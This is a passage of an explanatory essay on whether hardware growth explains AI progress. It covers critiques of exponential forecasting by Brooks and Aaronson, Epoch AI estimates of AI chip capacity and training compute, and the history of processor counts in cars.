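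Chip makers responded by putting more cores on each chip. Suppose a core runs at 80% of its full speed and needs only 80% of the voltage. Its switching power falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its full-speed level. Two such cores use about as much power as one core at full speed, and together they can do 60% more work. This helps explain why Bell and Gray's forecast of processing speed for 2010 was about right even though clock speeds had stalled.

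The extra work gets done only if the program can divide it. Amdahl's law gives the speedup from n cores when a share p of the work can run in parallel:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With 1,000 cores, a program that is half parallel runs only twice as fast, while one that is 99% parallel runs 91 times as fast. Kurzweil's reply holds here in that engineers did find a successor when clock speeds stalled, but that successor, adding more cores, sped up some programs far more than others. The arithmetic of neural networks divides very well among cores, which nobody could have learned from a chart of clock speeds.

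### Old machines in factories

Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, called one of the common errors "exponentialism". His example was Apple's iPod music player, whose storage at a price of about $400 grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Ten more annual doublings would have given a $400 device about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256 and cost much more. Growth slowed because buyers had little reason to pay for more space once a player could hold anyone's music collection, not because of a physical limit. Brooks also thought the breakthrough in deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was an isolated event that had taken thirty years of work, and that people were wrong to see it as a point on a rising curve.

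Another error Brooks identifies concerns deployment. Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes his claim that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to spread than people expect. Brooks told Inverse that he regularly saw decades-old equipment in factories, including PCs running Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. The owners have no reason to replace a machine that works. Similarly, if cars last 20 years and sales are steady, a new processor installed in every new car will take ten years to reach half the cars on the road.

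Brooks does not conclude that the new technology will fail. Econlib's (2018) interview with him about the essay begins with Amara's law, which is that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

A good reply is that existing equipment slows some things and speeds up others. Facebook can update its service at once because its users already own phones and PCs. The same is true of an AI system that runs on a company's servers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users two months later, none of whom had to buy a new machine. In this case, the spread of networks helped AI spread by giving developers a way to deliver a capability they had built elsewhere.

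Brooks gives his own example of fast growth in heavy equipment, which he says he did not expect. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year.

### Whether Moore's law can time AI

In *The Singularity Is Far*, his critique of Kurzweil's book, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2008) noted that Kurzweil finds exponential growth in transistor density, the number of cell phones and internet hosts, the cost of DNA sequencing and much else: "you name it, he’ll plot it on a log scale." Anything that grows by a constant percentage makes a straight line on such a scale, because equal distances stand for equal ratios. The lines for phones and brain scans therefore look alike, though the two have little in common beyond a steady growth rate.

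Aaronson granted that Kurzweil knows exponential curves eventually flatten, but he doubted that the trends would continue undisturbed until they reached physical limits. He saw progress as a few fragile victories that war or environmental damage could undo. In his own field, theoretical computer science, people learn to state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how to solve it, so they look for an easier question that has to be answered first, and he thought AI was in the same position. Pressed for a guess, he said human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

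Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied in the comments. He agreed that Moore's law was no use for predicting when AI would arrive, because AI depends on research breakthroughs, and their timing is very hard to predict. But he said this uncertainty was no reason to think AI was far off either, and that Aaronson was treating his not knowing how to build an AI as knowledge that it was distant. He compared AI to flight and atomic energy, which looked fifty years away or impossible both a century before they were achieved and five years before.

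Guessed dates like Aaronson's also have a poor historical basis. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached after centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

Yudkowsky's point separates two things that the critics often put together. One is an objection to an inference, namely that hardware growth doesn't by itself tell anyone when intelligent machines will arrive. The other is a forecast that they will arrive late. The objection is compatible with human-level AI in 2030 or in 3000, so it can be sound even if every slow forecast fails. (Yudkowsky may overstate it. If more computing reliably makes AI systems better, hardware trends carry some information about timing after all.)

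### How the critics' forecasts have done

Aaronson's guess looks bad. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. This is far from everything a person can do, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field has centuries to go. Aaronson had explained in 2008 why he wasn't spending his life on such questions, but in 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

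Later research also weakened an example that Nordmann used. He mocked the prediction that by 2020 people would communicate through brain implants as fast as they speak. The prediction was based on an improvement from 2 bits a minute to 40 between 2002 and 2006. It missed its date, but in 2023 a team at Stanford reported that an implant had let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

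Other forecasts are harder to judge. Allen and Greaves's date of 2045 is still to come. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford student project, reports that Gordon Moore thought a technological singularity would probably never occur. His forecast has no deadline by which it could be proved wrong.

Brooks has been more careful. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. He revisited the list in mid-2026. The table shows five of the entries.

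| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | LLMs, by Brooks's reckoning |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers this, with remote human help |
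| Electric cars at 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None, according to Brooks |

Brooks says in his January 2026 scorecard that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. They held up partly because of how he framed them. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is correct even if it never happens, so a date that was much too optimistic still counts as correct.

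Two of the scores are open to dispute. LLMs are deep neural networks, so it is odd to count them as the next thing beyond deep learning. They fit better with the view Brooks rejected in 2017, that deep learning would keep producing large gains. On driverless taxis, Brooks points out in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo's staff can send instructions to cars that get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that the requests backed up and cars blocked intersections. But Brooks agreed to count such a service as driverless when he judged the 50-city prediction. By that standard, his date of 2032 for a single city was years too late.

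Brooks has been less accurate about the mood of the field. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning that another "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Nearly three years later, it had not come. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he said in January 2025 that the world was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing scientists with AI programs. People still do both jobs, but his claim was easy to satisfy, since AI could take over much of the work before either job disappeared.

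Brooks's predictions about robots have held up best. He sees no convincing demonstration of a robot that can help an old person out of bed or carry a parcel from a van into a house, and he doesn't expect anyone to deploy a robot that does either before 2028. Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He says the homes in other companies' humanoid demonstrations are film sets, with wide, clear walkways and nobody in them.

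## The view that capability comes from concentrated computing power

People who credit data centers with AI's progress agree with the critics that brake controllers contribute nothing to intelligence. But they think machines are quickly becoming more capable because developers can run very large computations on thousands of fast chips at once, and because researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result with fewer operations.

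The main evidence for this view is scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes. Errors fall as data and computation increase, along a curve regular enough that developers use it to plan new models. According to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, OpenAI needed about 2.3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, and about 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly 9,000 times as many, to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

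Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that technology leaders take the scaling laws to mean that whoever has the most computing power will build the most advanced systems. Many of those leaders sell computing power or AI systems, so they have a financial interest in the claim. The economists and investors who raise doubts in the same article mostly question whether the spending will be profitable rather than whether it makes AI better.

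### Where the world's computing power was before 2007

Hilbert and López's inventory is a good starting point because it covers nearly every kind of computer and ends before AI companies began buying chips in bulk. It covers 60 technologies for storing, communicating or computing information from 1986 to 2007, and the computing part draws on about 300 sources. Hilbert and López estimated installed computing capacity in instructions per second (IPS), and the growth rates in the table are calculated from their totals.

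| Year | World computing capacity | Annual growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 730 tera-IPS (7.3 × 10¹⁴) | |
| 1993 | 22.5 peta-IPS (2.25 × 10¹⁶) | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 exa-IPS (1.8 × 10¹⁸) | 87% |
| 2007 | 196 exa-IPS (1.96 × 10²⁰) | 95% |

A change in the mix of chips could explain why growth in computing power sped up, though a believer in accelerating returns could take the speedup as confirmation. When the parts of a total grow at different steady rates, the total's growth rate always rises, because the fastest-growing part makes up more of it each year. Microcontrollers held most of the world's computing power until the mid-1990s, when graphics chips overtook them. A graphics chip draws a picture by doing the same simple calculation for many points at once, so designers could add capacity by adding more parallel circuits.

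General-purpose computers held 41% of total computing capacity in 1986 and 3% in 2007. The 2012 edition of the inventory used updated data and raised the 2011 edition's annual growth rates from 58% to 61% for general-purpose capacity and from 83% to 86% for application-specific capacity. Over 21 years, the three-point increase multiplies the overall growth of general-purpose capacity by about 1.5.

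Hilbert and López concluded that computers could process more information among themselves, through embedded chips, than people could with the machines they operate. This is weaker support than it may seem for Tennenhouse's picture of machines working without people, because by 2007 the largest part of the application-specific capacity was in graphics chips, and many of those were inside PCs, drawing whatever the user was looking at. The 97% is therefore not the share held by appliances.

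The inventory's list of general-purpose computers is complete, but its application-specific group includes only microcontrollers, graphics chips and signal processors (which convert between analog and digital signals in devices such as modems). Adding the missing kinds would push the general-purpose share below 3%. Counting instructions is also a crude measure, since one instruction can do much more work on one chip than on another.

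Installed capacity includes idle machines, which is its most important limit as evidence about AI. In the 2007 figures that Naik extracts from the inventory, supercomputers had 0.03% of installed general-purpose capacity but 4% of the capacity in use, because they run around the clock while PCs are mostly idle. Supercomputers could apply the most computing power to a single problem, but they made up only about one part in 100,000 of all computing capacity, including graphics chips and microcontrollers.

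### Counting AI chips

On this view, the chips that matter most are AI accelerators, which do neural-network arithmetic in data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, has published estimates of their number, converted to a common unit called the H100-equivalent. As its *AI Chip Sales* explains, Epoch divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

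Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers most of the numbers. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it starts with reported revenue, splits that among chip models and divides by estimated prices. Epoch's *Methodology* compares the result with public statements by Nvidia's chief executive, who said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's method gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The agreement is reasonable for an indirect method, though the chief executive's figures look rounded. For most chips, the top of Epoch's 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

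Epoch AI released its first total for global AI computing power on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents and estimated that the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average electricity consumption of New York City. In May, Epoch AI estimated that sales through the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents. Both totals include chips that buyers had not yet installed and leave out gaming graphics chips and the chips Nvidia sells for self-driving cars.

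The unit also ignores memory, which often limits how fast a finished model answers requests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for "agentic inference", or running finished models on long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains Epoch's method. In Epoch's performance model, Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200, a much larger advantage than it has in peak speed. The 4.6-fold figure is also an estimate of potential, and when Epoch checked its performance model against a real AI system, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

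### Seven months or nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. On October 29 it published an estimate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. Epoch fitted both trends to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, and they differ mainly in the period they cover.

Sales jumped in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that they grew roughly sixfold that year. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average about 3.3-fold a year, so the surge is enough to account for the faster estimate. Epoch gave a 90% interval of 6 to 8 months for the January figure. The October figure falls outside that interval but doesn't contradict it, because the interval was for the average since 2022 and wasn't a forecast.

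Three more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply annual sales by 36, while three years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply them by 16. The later rate, 2.5-fold, is the better guide for forecasts because it leaves out a one-time surge. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch says the evidence for this is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

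The number of chips in use can keep growing quickly for a while after sales growth slows. Epoch estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times the 2024 figure. If buyers acquired 0.35 units of capacity before 2024, 1 unit in 2024 and 2.7 in 2025, for example, the stock would triple from 1.35 to 4.05 units. The stock was so small after the surge of 2023 that each new year's purchases exceeded it.

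### Microcontrollers and accelerators compared

A rough calculation shows how much the distribution of the world's computing power has changed since microcontrollers held most of it. The calculation uses analysts' figure of 30.9 billion microcontrollers shipped in one year and assumes that ten years of shipments at that rate are all still working. It also assumes that each chip executes between 10 million and 100 million instructions per second, and that one H100-equivalent does about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

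- The number of microcontrollers is 30.9 × 10⁹ × 10 = 3.09 × 10¹¹.
- Their total computing power is between 3.1 × 10¹⁸ and 3.1 × 10¹⁹ instructions per second.
- The total for the accelerators is 15 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 1.5 × 10²² operations per second.

The accelerators come out roughly 500 to 5,000 times larger, but the comparison uses different units. A microcontroller's instruction may multiply two numbers, move one, or check whether a button is pressed. An accelerator's operation is one step of arithmetic, usually on numbers with few digits. The speeds are also assumptions. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with the 8-bit numbers Epoch uses, and real programs reach only part of either peak.

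The conclusion doesn't depend on getting these details right. For microcontrollers to match the accelerators, the average one would have to execute almost 50 billion instructions per second, far more than a chip that runs a dishwasher can. Even if each microcontroller instruction counted as four accelerator operations, the accelerators would still be ahead by a factor of more than 100.

With the same caution about units, the accelerators have about 75 times the capacity that Hilbert and López found in the whole world in 2007. Construction Physics describes a typical AI data center as having around 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, these give one data center about half the world's 2007 capacity.

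Phones are a harder case for this view than microcontrollers. If a billion phones could each do 10¹³ low-precision operations per second, which is less than makers advertise for their best recent models, their combined 10²² would be close to the total for the accelerators. So the argument has to be that computing power in one place can do things that the same amount spread over a billion phones can't, not only that data centers have more computing power than everything else.

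This view is largely true of training. In each round of training, every chip, or group of chips, works on a different batch of examples and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The chips then exchange these changes so that they all start the next round with the same model. A large model has hundreds of billions of numbers, and a run can take hundreds of thousands of rounds. Fast cables connect the chips inside a data center, but phones on home and mobile connections would spend nearly all their time waiting for one another. Small devices also lack the memory. At one byte per number, a model with 100 billion numbers takes up 100 gigabytes, and a microcontroller with a megabyte of memory could hold a hundred-thousandth of it.

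### Who uses the accelerators

Accelerators are housed together in large data centers, but the companies that build the most advanced models use only a minority of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which exist mainly to develop such models, used about 20 to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate is a range because nobody knows how long buyers take to install new chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were working at that date if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

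In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave figures for those three and for the AI divisions of Google and Meta.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
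| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. Epoch's judgment that the five together used "probably" less than half therefore depends on fairly quick installation. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers, smaller developers and recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

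Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from such companies.

These shares weaken any argument that uses the world total of AI chips to measure what the leading developers can do. They weaken the claim about concentration less, because a single model depends on how much computing power one developer can bring together. Epoch AI says a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. It also found that the computing power of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the record was about 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

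### Why training runs grew faster than the hardware

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a product of four quantities:

C = n × s × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each, u is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. If a developer runs 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second for 100 days, C is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it had identified, took 5 × 10²⁶.

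According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the training compute of the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Epoch estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Both rates are much faster than Moore's law. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch's breakdown of the growth since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.7 times as many chips, ran them for 1.5 times as long and bought chips 1.4 times as fast. These factors multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the measured growth, but the estimates cover different models and years.

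Faster chips are therefore the smallest of the three factors. The growth in the length of training runs can't continue for long. If runs started at 100 days and grew by half every year, they would take more than two years by the fifth year, and few developers would wait that long while rivals trained newer models with better methods. Without longer runs, the other two factors give growth of about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Heffernan gives for the performance of the leading AI supercomputers.

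There are signs that growth has already slowed. Training Grok 4 took about 24 times as much computation as training GPT-4, and the models were released 28 months apart, which implies growth of 3.9-fold a year. However, two models are too few to establish a trend. Epoch also has little data on how leading companies have trained their models since early 2025, so claims about the growth of training compute in 2026 are mostly extrapolations.

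### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Researchers measure this as algorithmic efficiency. They choose a fixed level of performance and ask how much computation different generations of methods need to reach it. If a new method needs a third as much, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines this with the physical quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

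A developer who uses ten times as many operations and a method three times as efficient has 30 times as much effective compute, meaning that the old method would need 30 times the original number of operations to match the result.

AlexNet, a neural network, won a contest in recognizing objects in photographs in 2012. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computation needed to match it then fell about threefold a year. Studies of language models found similar or faster rates over shorter periods. The report also cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues of about sixfold a year. Most of the gains came from many small changes, and only a few from breakthroughs.

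Genewein and colleagues estimate annual growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors: computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

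The spending factor describes the past decade and looks too high for the present. Epoch found that the largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Heffernan cites Epoch's estimate that the computing performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two (1.70 × 1.49) gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year, the same as Epoch's October estimate for chip sales. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment.

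The growth of effective compute therefore depends heavily on which estimates go into the calculation.

| Estimate of physical growth per year | Effective growth if algorithms improve 3-fold | Effective growth if algorithms improve 6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, since 2024: 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 15-fold |
| Hardware and spending, past decade: 3.75-fold | 11-fold | 23-fold |
| Training of notable models, 2010 to 2025: 4.1-fold | 12-fold | 25-fold |
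| Training of leading language models, since 2020: 5-fold | 15-fold | 30-fold |

The highest figure is four times the lowest. If both growth rates continued for five years, the results would differ by a factor of about 1,000. The rows also measure different things, since the first covers what the whole industry can run and the last two cover what goes into a single model.

Multiplying the factors is a fair way to describe the past, but it is less reliable as a forecast because the factors depend on one another. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which takes chips. Epoch estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of models. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, algorithms might improve more slowly too, and both would slow the growth of effective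 compute. Treating efficiency as one number is also a problem, because a method that recognizes photographs with a third of the computation may not help in writing software.

People disagree about how much capability increases with effective compute. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces one step a year. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. They think the truth could be either of these or something in between.

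### What mass-market computing contributed

Ordinary computers also contributed to AI, and people who attribute it to data centers can be too quick to dismiss them. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT appeared, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Drawing game scenes takes arithmetic similar to that of neural networks, so engineers could adapt the designs, and factories could easily switch to the new chips. Developers also trained AI on the vast amounts of text that people had already put into digital form.

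The essay overstates how fast the world's AI computing capacity has grown since the beginning of 2022. It gives a factor of 1,000, but even Epoch's faster trend gives only about 215 by the middle of 2026. Its historical point still seems right. Gamers paid for much of the development of the chips that later ran AI, and internet users wrote much of the text it was trained on. This gives some support to forecasters who expected growing hardware and networks to bring intelligent machines, but it doesn't support counting microcontrollers.

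### How long the concentration can continue

The leading AI developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world total, and they and the world stock keep growing at those rates. The two developers' share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power can't grow much faster than the supply of chips.

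Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch expected that spending to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Four doublings would take it to about 16%, and two more to over 60%, unless AI made the world economy grow much faster. Epoch does not expect AI progress to stall when growth slows. Companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips, each new generation of chips is better, and researchers can keep improving their methods on existing machines.

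## Processors in cars

Computing within cars is also becoming more concentrated. For about forty years engineers added small processors, usually one function at a time, but they are now starting to merge these into a few large ones. Published counts cover most of that period, so cars are a good test of whether a product with more processors can do more.

### The first engine controllers

According to IEEE Spectrum's *This Car Runs on Code*, the first microcomputer in a production car was in the 1977 Oldsmobile Toronado. It controlled only the timing of the sparks that ignite the fuel. A year later General Motors (GM) offered a trip computer on the Cadillac Seville that displayed speed, fuel and engine information. GM also used the trip computer's chip, a modified Motorola 6802, to test whether one microprocessor could handle several jobs, including fuel injection and cruise control. By 1981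 GM was putting microprocessor engine controls in all the passenger cars it built in the United States.

GM moved that fast largely because of pollution law. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars, and after several delays strict limits took effect around 1981. Carmakers relied on a catalytic converter that removes three pollutants at once, but it works well only if the engine uses about 14.7 kilograms of air for each kilogram of gasoline. A carburetor, which uses the flow of air to draw in fuel, can't hold that ratio closely as the engine warms up or the car climbs a hill, and it can't detect when the ratio is wrong. An electronic controller can read an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and correct the fuel supply many times a second, which engineers call closed-loop control.

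GlobalSpec's *Embedded Systems Design*, a textbook introduction, attributes most of a 90% fall in car emissions over 20 years to microprocessors in the engine. That seems to overstate their role, since catalytic converters caused much of the fall, though the converters depended on the engine controller.

Carmakers could afford all this because microcontrollers had become cheap. By 1976 Intel was selling the 8048, which later became cheap enough to go into PC keyboards. In 1983 Ford used a 16-bit Intel microcontroller to run fuel injection in the Escort, a small mass-market car. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Cars Smarter* describes that chip as the only microprocessor in the car.

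### What one controller does

An engine controller repeats a short cycle for as long as the engine runs. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, a four-cylinder engine fires once every 10 milliseconds, and in that time the controller has to do three things:

1. It reads sensors for the position of the crankshaft, the flow of air, the temperature and the oxygen in the exhaust.
2. It looks up the right spark timing and amount of fuel in tables that engineers filled in by testing the engine, and corrects them for current conditions.
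3. It fires the spark plug and opens the fuel injector for the calculated time.

HowStuffWorks' *How Car Computers Work* gives the example of a controller with a 40 MHz processor and less than a megabyte of code. That processor runs 400,000 clock cycles between firings. The crankshaft turns one degree in about 56 microseconds, or 2,200 cycles, so the processor can time a spark to within a degree fairly easily.

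Other controllers run similar cycles with different deadlines. IEEE Spectrum describes software for a GM hybrid transmission that analyzes hundreds of inputs every 10 milliseconds. An airbag controller spends nearly all its time checking about a dozen sensors. In a multiple collision, it has 15 to 40 milliseconds to select which airbags to fire and in what order.

These are demanding jobs, but each is as narrow as an antilock brake's, and engineers worked out the rules in advance.

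### Why each function brought its own box

In *Zones of Influence*, Edwards explains that carmakers asked specialists in each area to develop the hardware. A brake supplier could then deliver brakes and their controller as one tested product, which the carmaker bolted in and connected to the car's network. With this arrangement, a fault in the seat controller was also unlikely to affect the brakes, and a buyer who didn't order heated seats didn't pay for their electronics.

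Even small improvements could add a processor to a car. WardsAuto's *Growing Bit by Bit* describes a power seat that once needed only a rocker switch. To make the seat remember each driver's position, engineers added an 8-bit microcontroller that receives messages from the keyless-entry system. Unlocking a car could involve several computers. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2010) gives the example of a module in the trunk that receives the key fob's signal and wakes separate computers to unlock the four doors.

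IEEE Spectrum quotes Manfred Broy, a professor of informatics in Munich, who counted 250 to 300 functions that the driver and passengers use in a premium car. With 70 to 100 electronic control units (ECUs), that is only about three or four functions per ECU.

Electronics also rose from around 5% of the cost of a car in the late 1970s to 15% by 2005, according to the same article. Broy put software and electronics together at 35 to 40% of the cost of premium cars. Some experts expected electronics to reach 50% of the cost of conventional cars and 80% of the cost of hybrids within ten years of the 2009 article.

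That forecast now looks far too high. *The automotive software and electronics market through 2035* (Hepp, Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey study, estimates the world market at $336 billion in 2025, including wiring, sensors and power electronics but not battery cells. That is about $3,700 for each of the roughly 90 million new vehicles. It would be half the cost of the average vehicle only if that vehicle cost about $7,500.

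### The published counts

Some writers count processors and others count ECUs, and a few don't define their unit.

| Year | Car | Count | Unit | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Oldsmobile Toronado | 1 | ECUs | IEEE Spectrum | History of the model |
| 1983 | Ford Escort | 1 | Processors | Semiconductor Engineering | History of the model |
| 2002 | Average new car | 12 | Processors | Turley | Not stated |
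| 2002 | BMW 7-series | 63 | Processors | Turley | Not stated |
| 2002 | Mercedes S-class | 65 | Processors | Turley | Not stated |
| 2003 | A Volvo and a Mercedes | 50 and 100 | "Embedded systems" | zshujon | Repeated from a trade article |
| 2006 | Toyota Prius | 23 | ECUs | motors.mega.mu | Mechanics' documents |
| 2009 | Low-end cars | 30 to 50 | ECUs | IEEE Spectrum | General estimate |
| 2009 | Premium cars | 70 to 100 | ECUs | IEEE Spectrum | General estimate |
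| 2010 | Basic cars | At least 30 | ECUs | Pittsburgh Post-Gazette | General estimate |
| 2010 | Some luxury cars | Up to 100 | ECUs | Pittsburgh Post-Gazette | General estimate |
| 2010 | Range Rover | 41 | ECUs | motors.mega.mu | Mechanics' documents |
| 2014 | Range Rover | 98 | ECUs | motors.mega.mu | Mechanics' documents |
| 2014 | Toyota Prius | 40 | ECUs | motors.mega.mu | Mechanics' documents |
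| 2021 | Low-end cars | Approaching 100 | ECUs | Charette | General estimate |
| 2021 | High-end cars such as the BMW 7-series | 150 or more | ECUs | Charette | General estimate |

The Range Rover and Prius figures are the closest to measurements. They appear in motors.mega.mu's *Risk of Cyber-Threats May Increase as Cars Load up on Computers* (2014), a news report on a survey of how easily hackers could attack various cars. Valasek (2014) explains in *Remote survey paper (car hacking)* that he and his colleague took the information from the manufacturers' websites for mechanics and did not physically examine the cars. Those sites are a good source because mechanics need to know which units a car contains, but the units could still vary between cars with different optional equipment.

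The round numbers are weaker evidence. Both figures for 2003 come from *Embedded Systems in Cars*, a set of study notes by zshujon that gives them in one sentence and refers the reader to an article on embedded.com. If the Mercedes was an S-class, its reported count rose from 65 to 100 in a year, which is more likely to reflect a change of unit or generous rounding than 35 new processors.

The recent claim that luxury cars have 150 ECUs usually comes from Charette's *How Software Is Eating the Car* (2021), which says only that they "may contain" that many. News sites and blogs copied the passage. McKinsey's *Getting ready for next-generation E/E architecture with zonal compute* (June 2023) also mentions 150 or more in some premium vehicles but gives no source, so it may not be an independent count.

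### Whether the growth was exponential

Charette also wrote IEEE Spectrum's 2009 article, so the two articles make a fairly consistent series for premium cars. The number of ECUs grew from 1 in 1977 to between 70 and 100 in 2009. Using the midpoint of 85, this is average growth of 15% a year, or a doubling every five years. At that rate, premium cars would have had about 450 ECUs by 2021. Charette reports 100 in about 2011 and 150 or more in 2021, which is growth of roughly 4% a year, or a doubling every 17 years. A constant increase of five ECUs a year would fit those two figures just as well.

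It isn't clear that growth was exponential even before 2009, because a 32-year average doesn't show whether the rate changed. At a steady 15% a year, a premium car would have had 32 ECUs in 2002. Turley counted 65 processors in that year's S-class, which fits if each ECU held two on average. If most ECUs held one, the S-class already had far more of them than steady growth would give, and growth had slowed by 2002.

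The two individual models are weak evidence of exponential growth, because each has figures for only two dates, and any increase between two dates fits an exponential curve. The Range Rover's processor count grew by 24% a year between 2010 and 2014, and the Prius's by 7% a year between 2006 and 2014. Land Rover replaced the Range Rover with a completely new design in 2012, so that model's count probably rose in a single jump.

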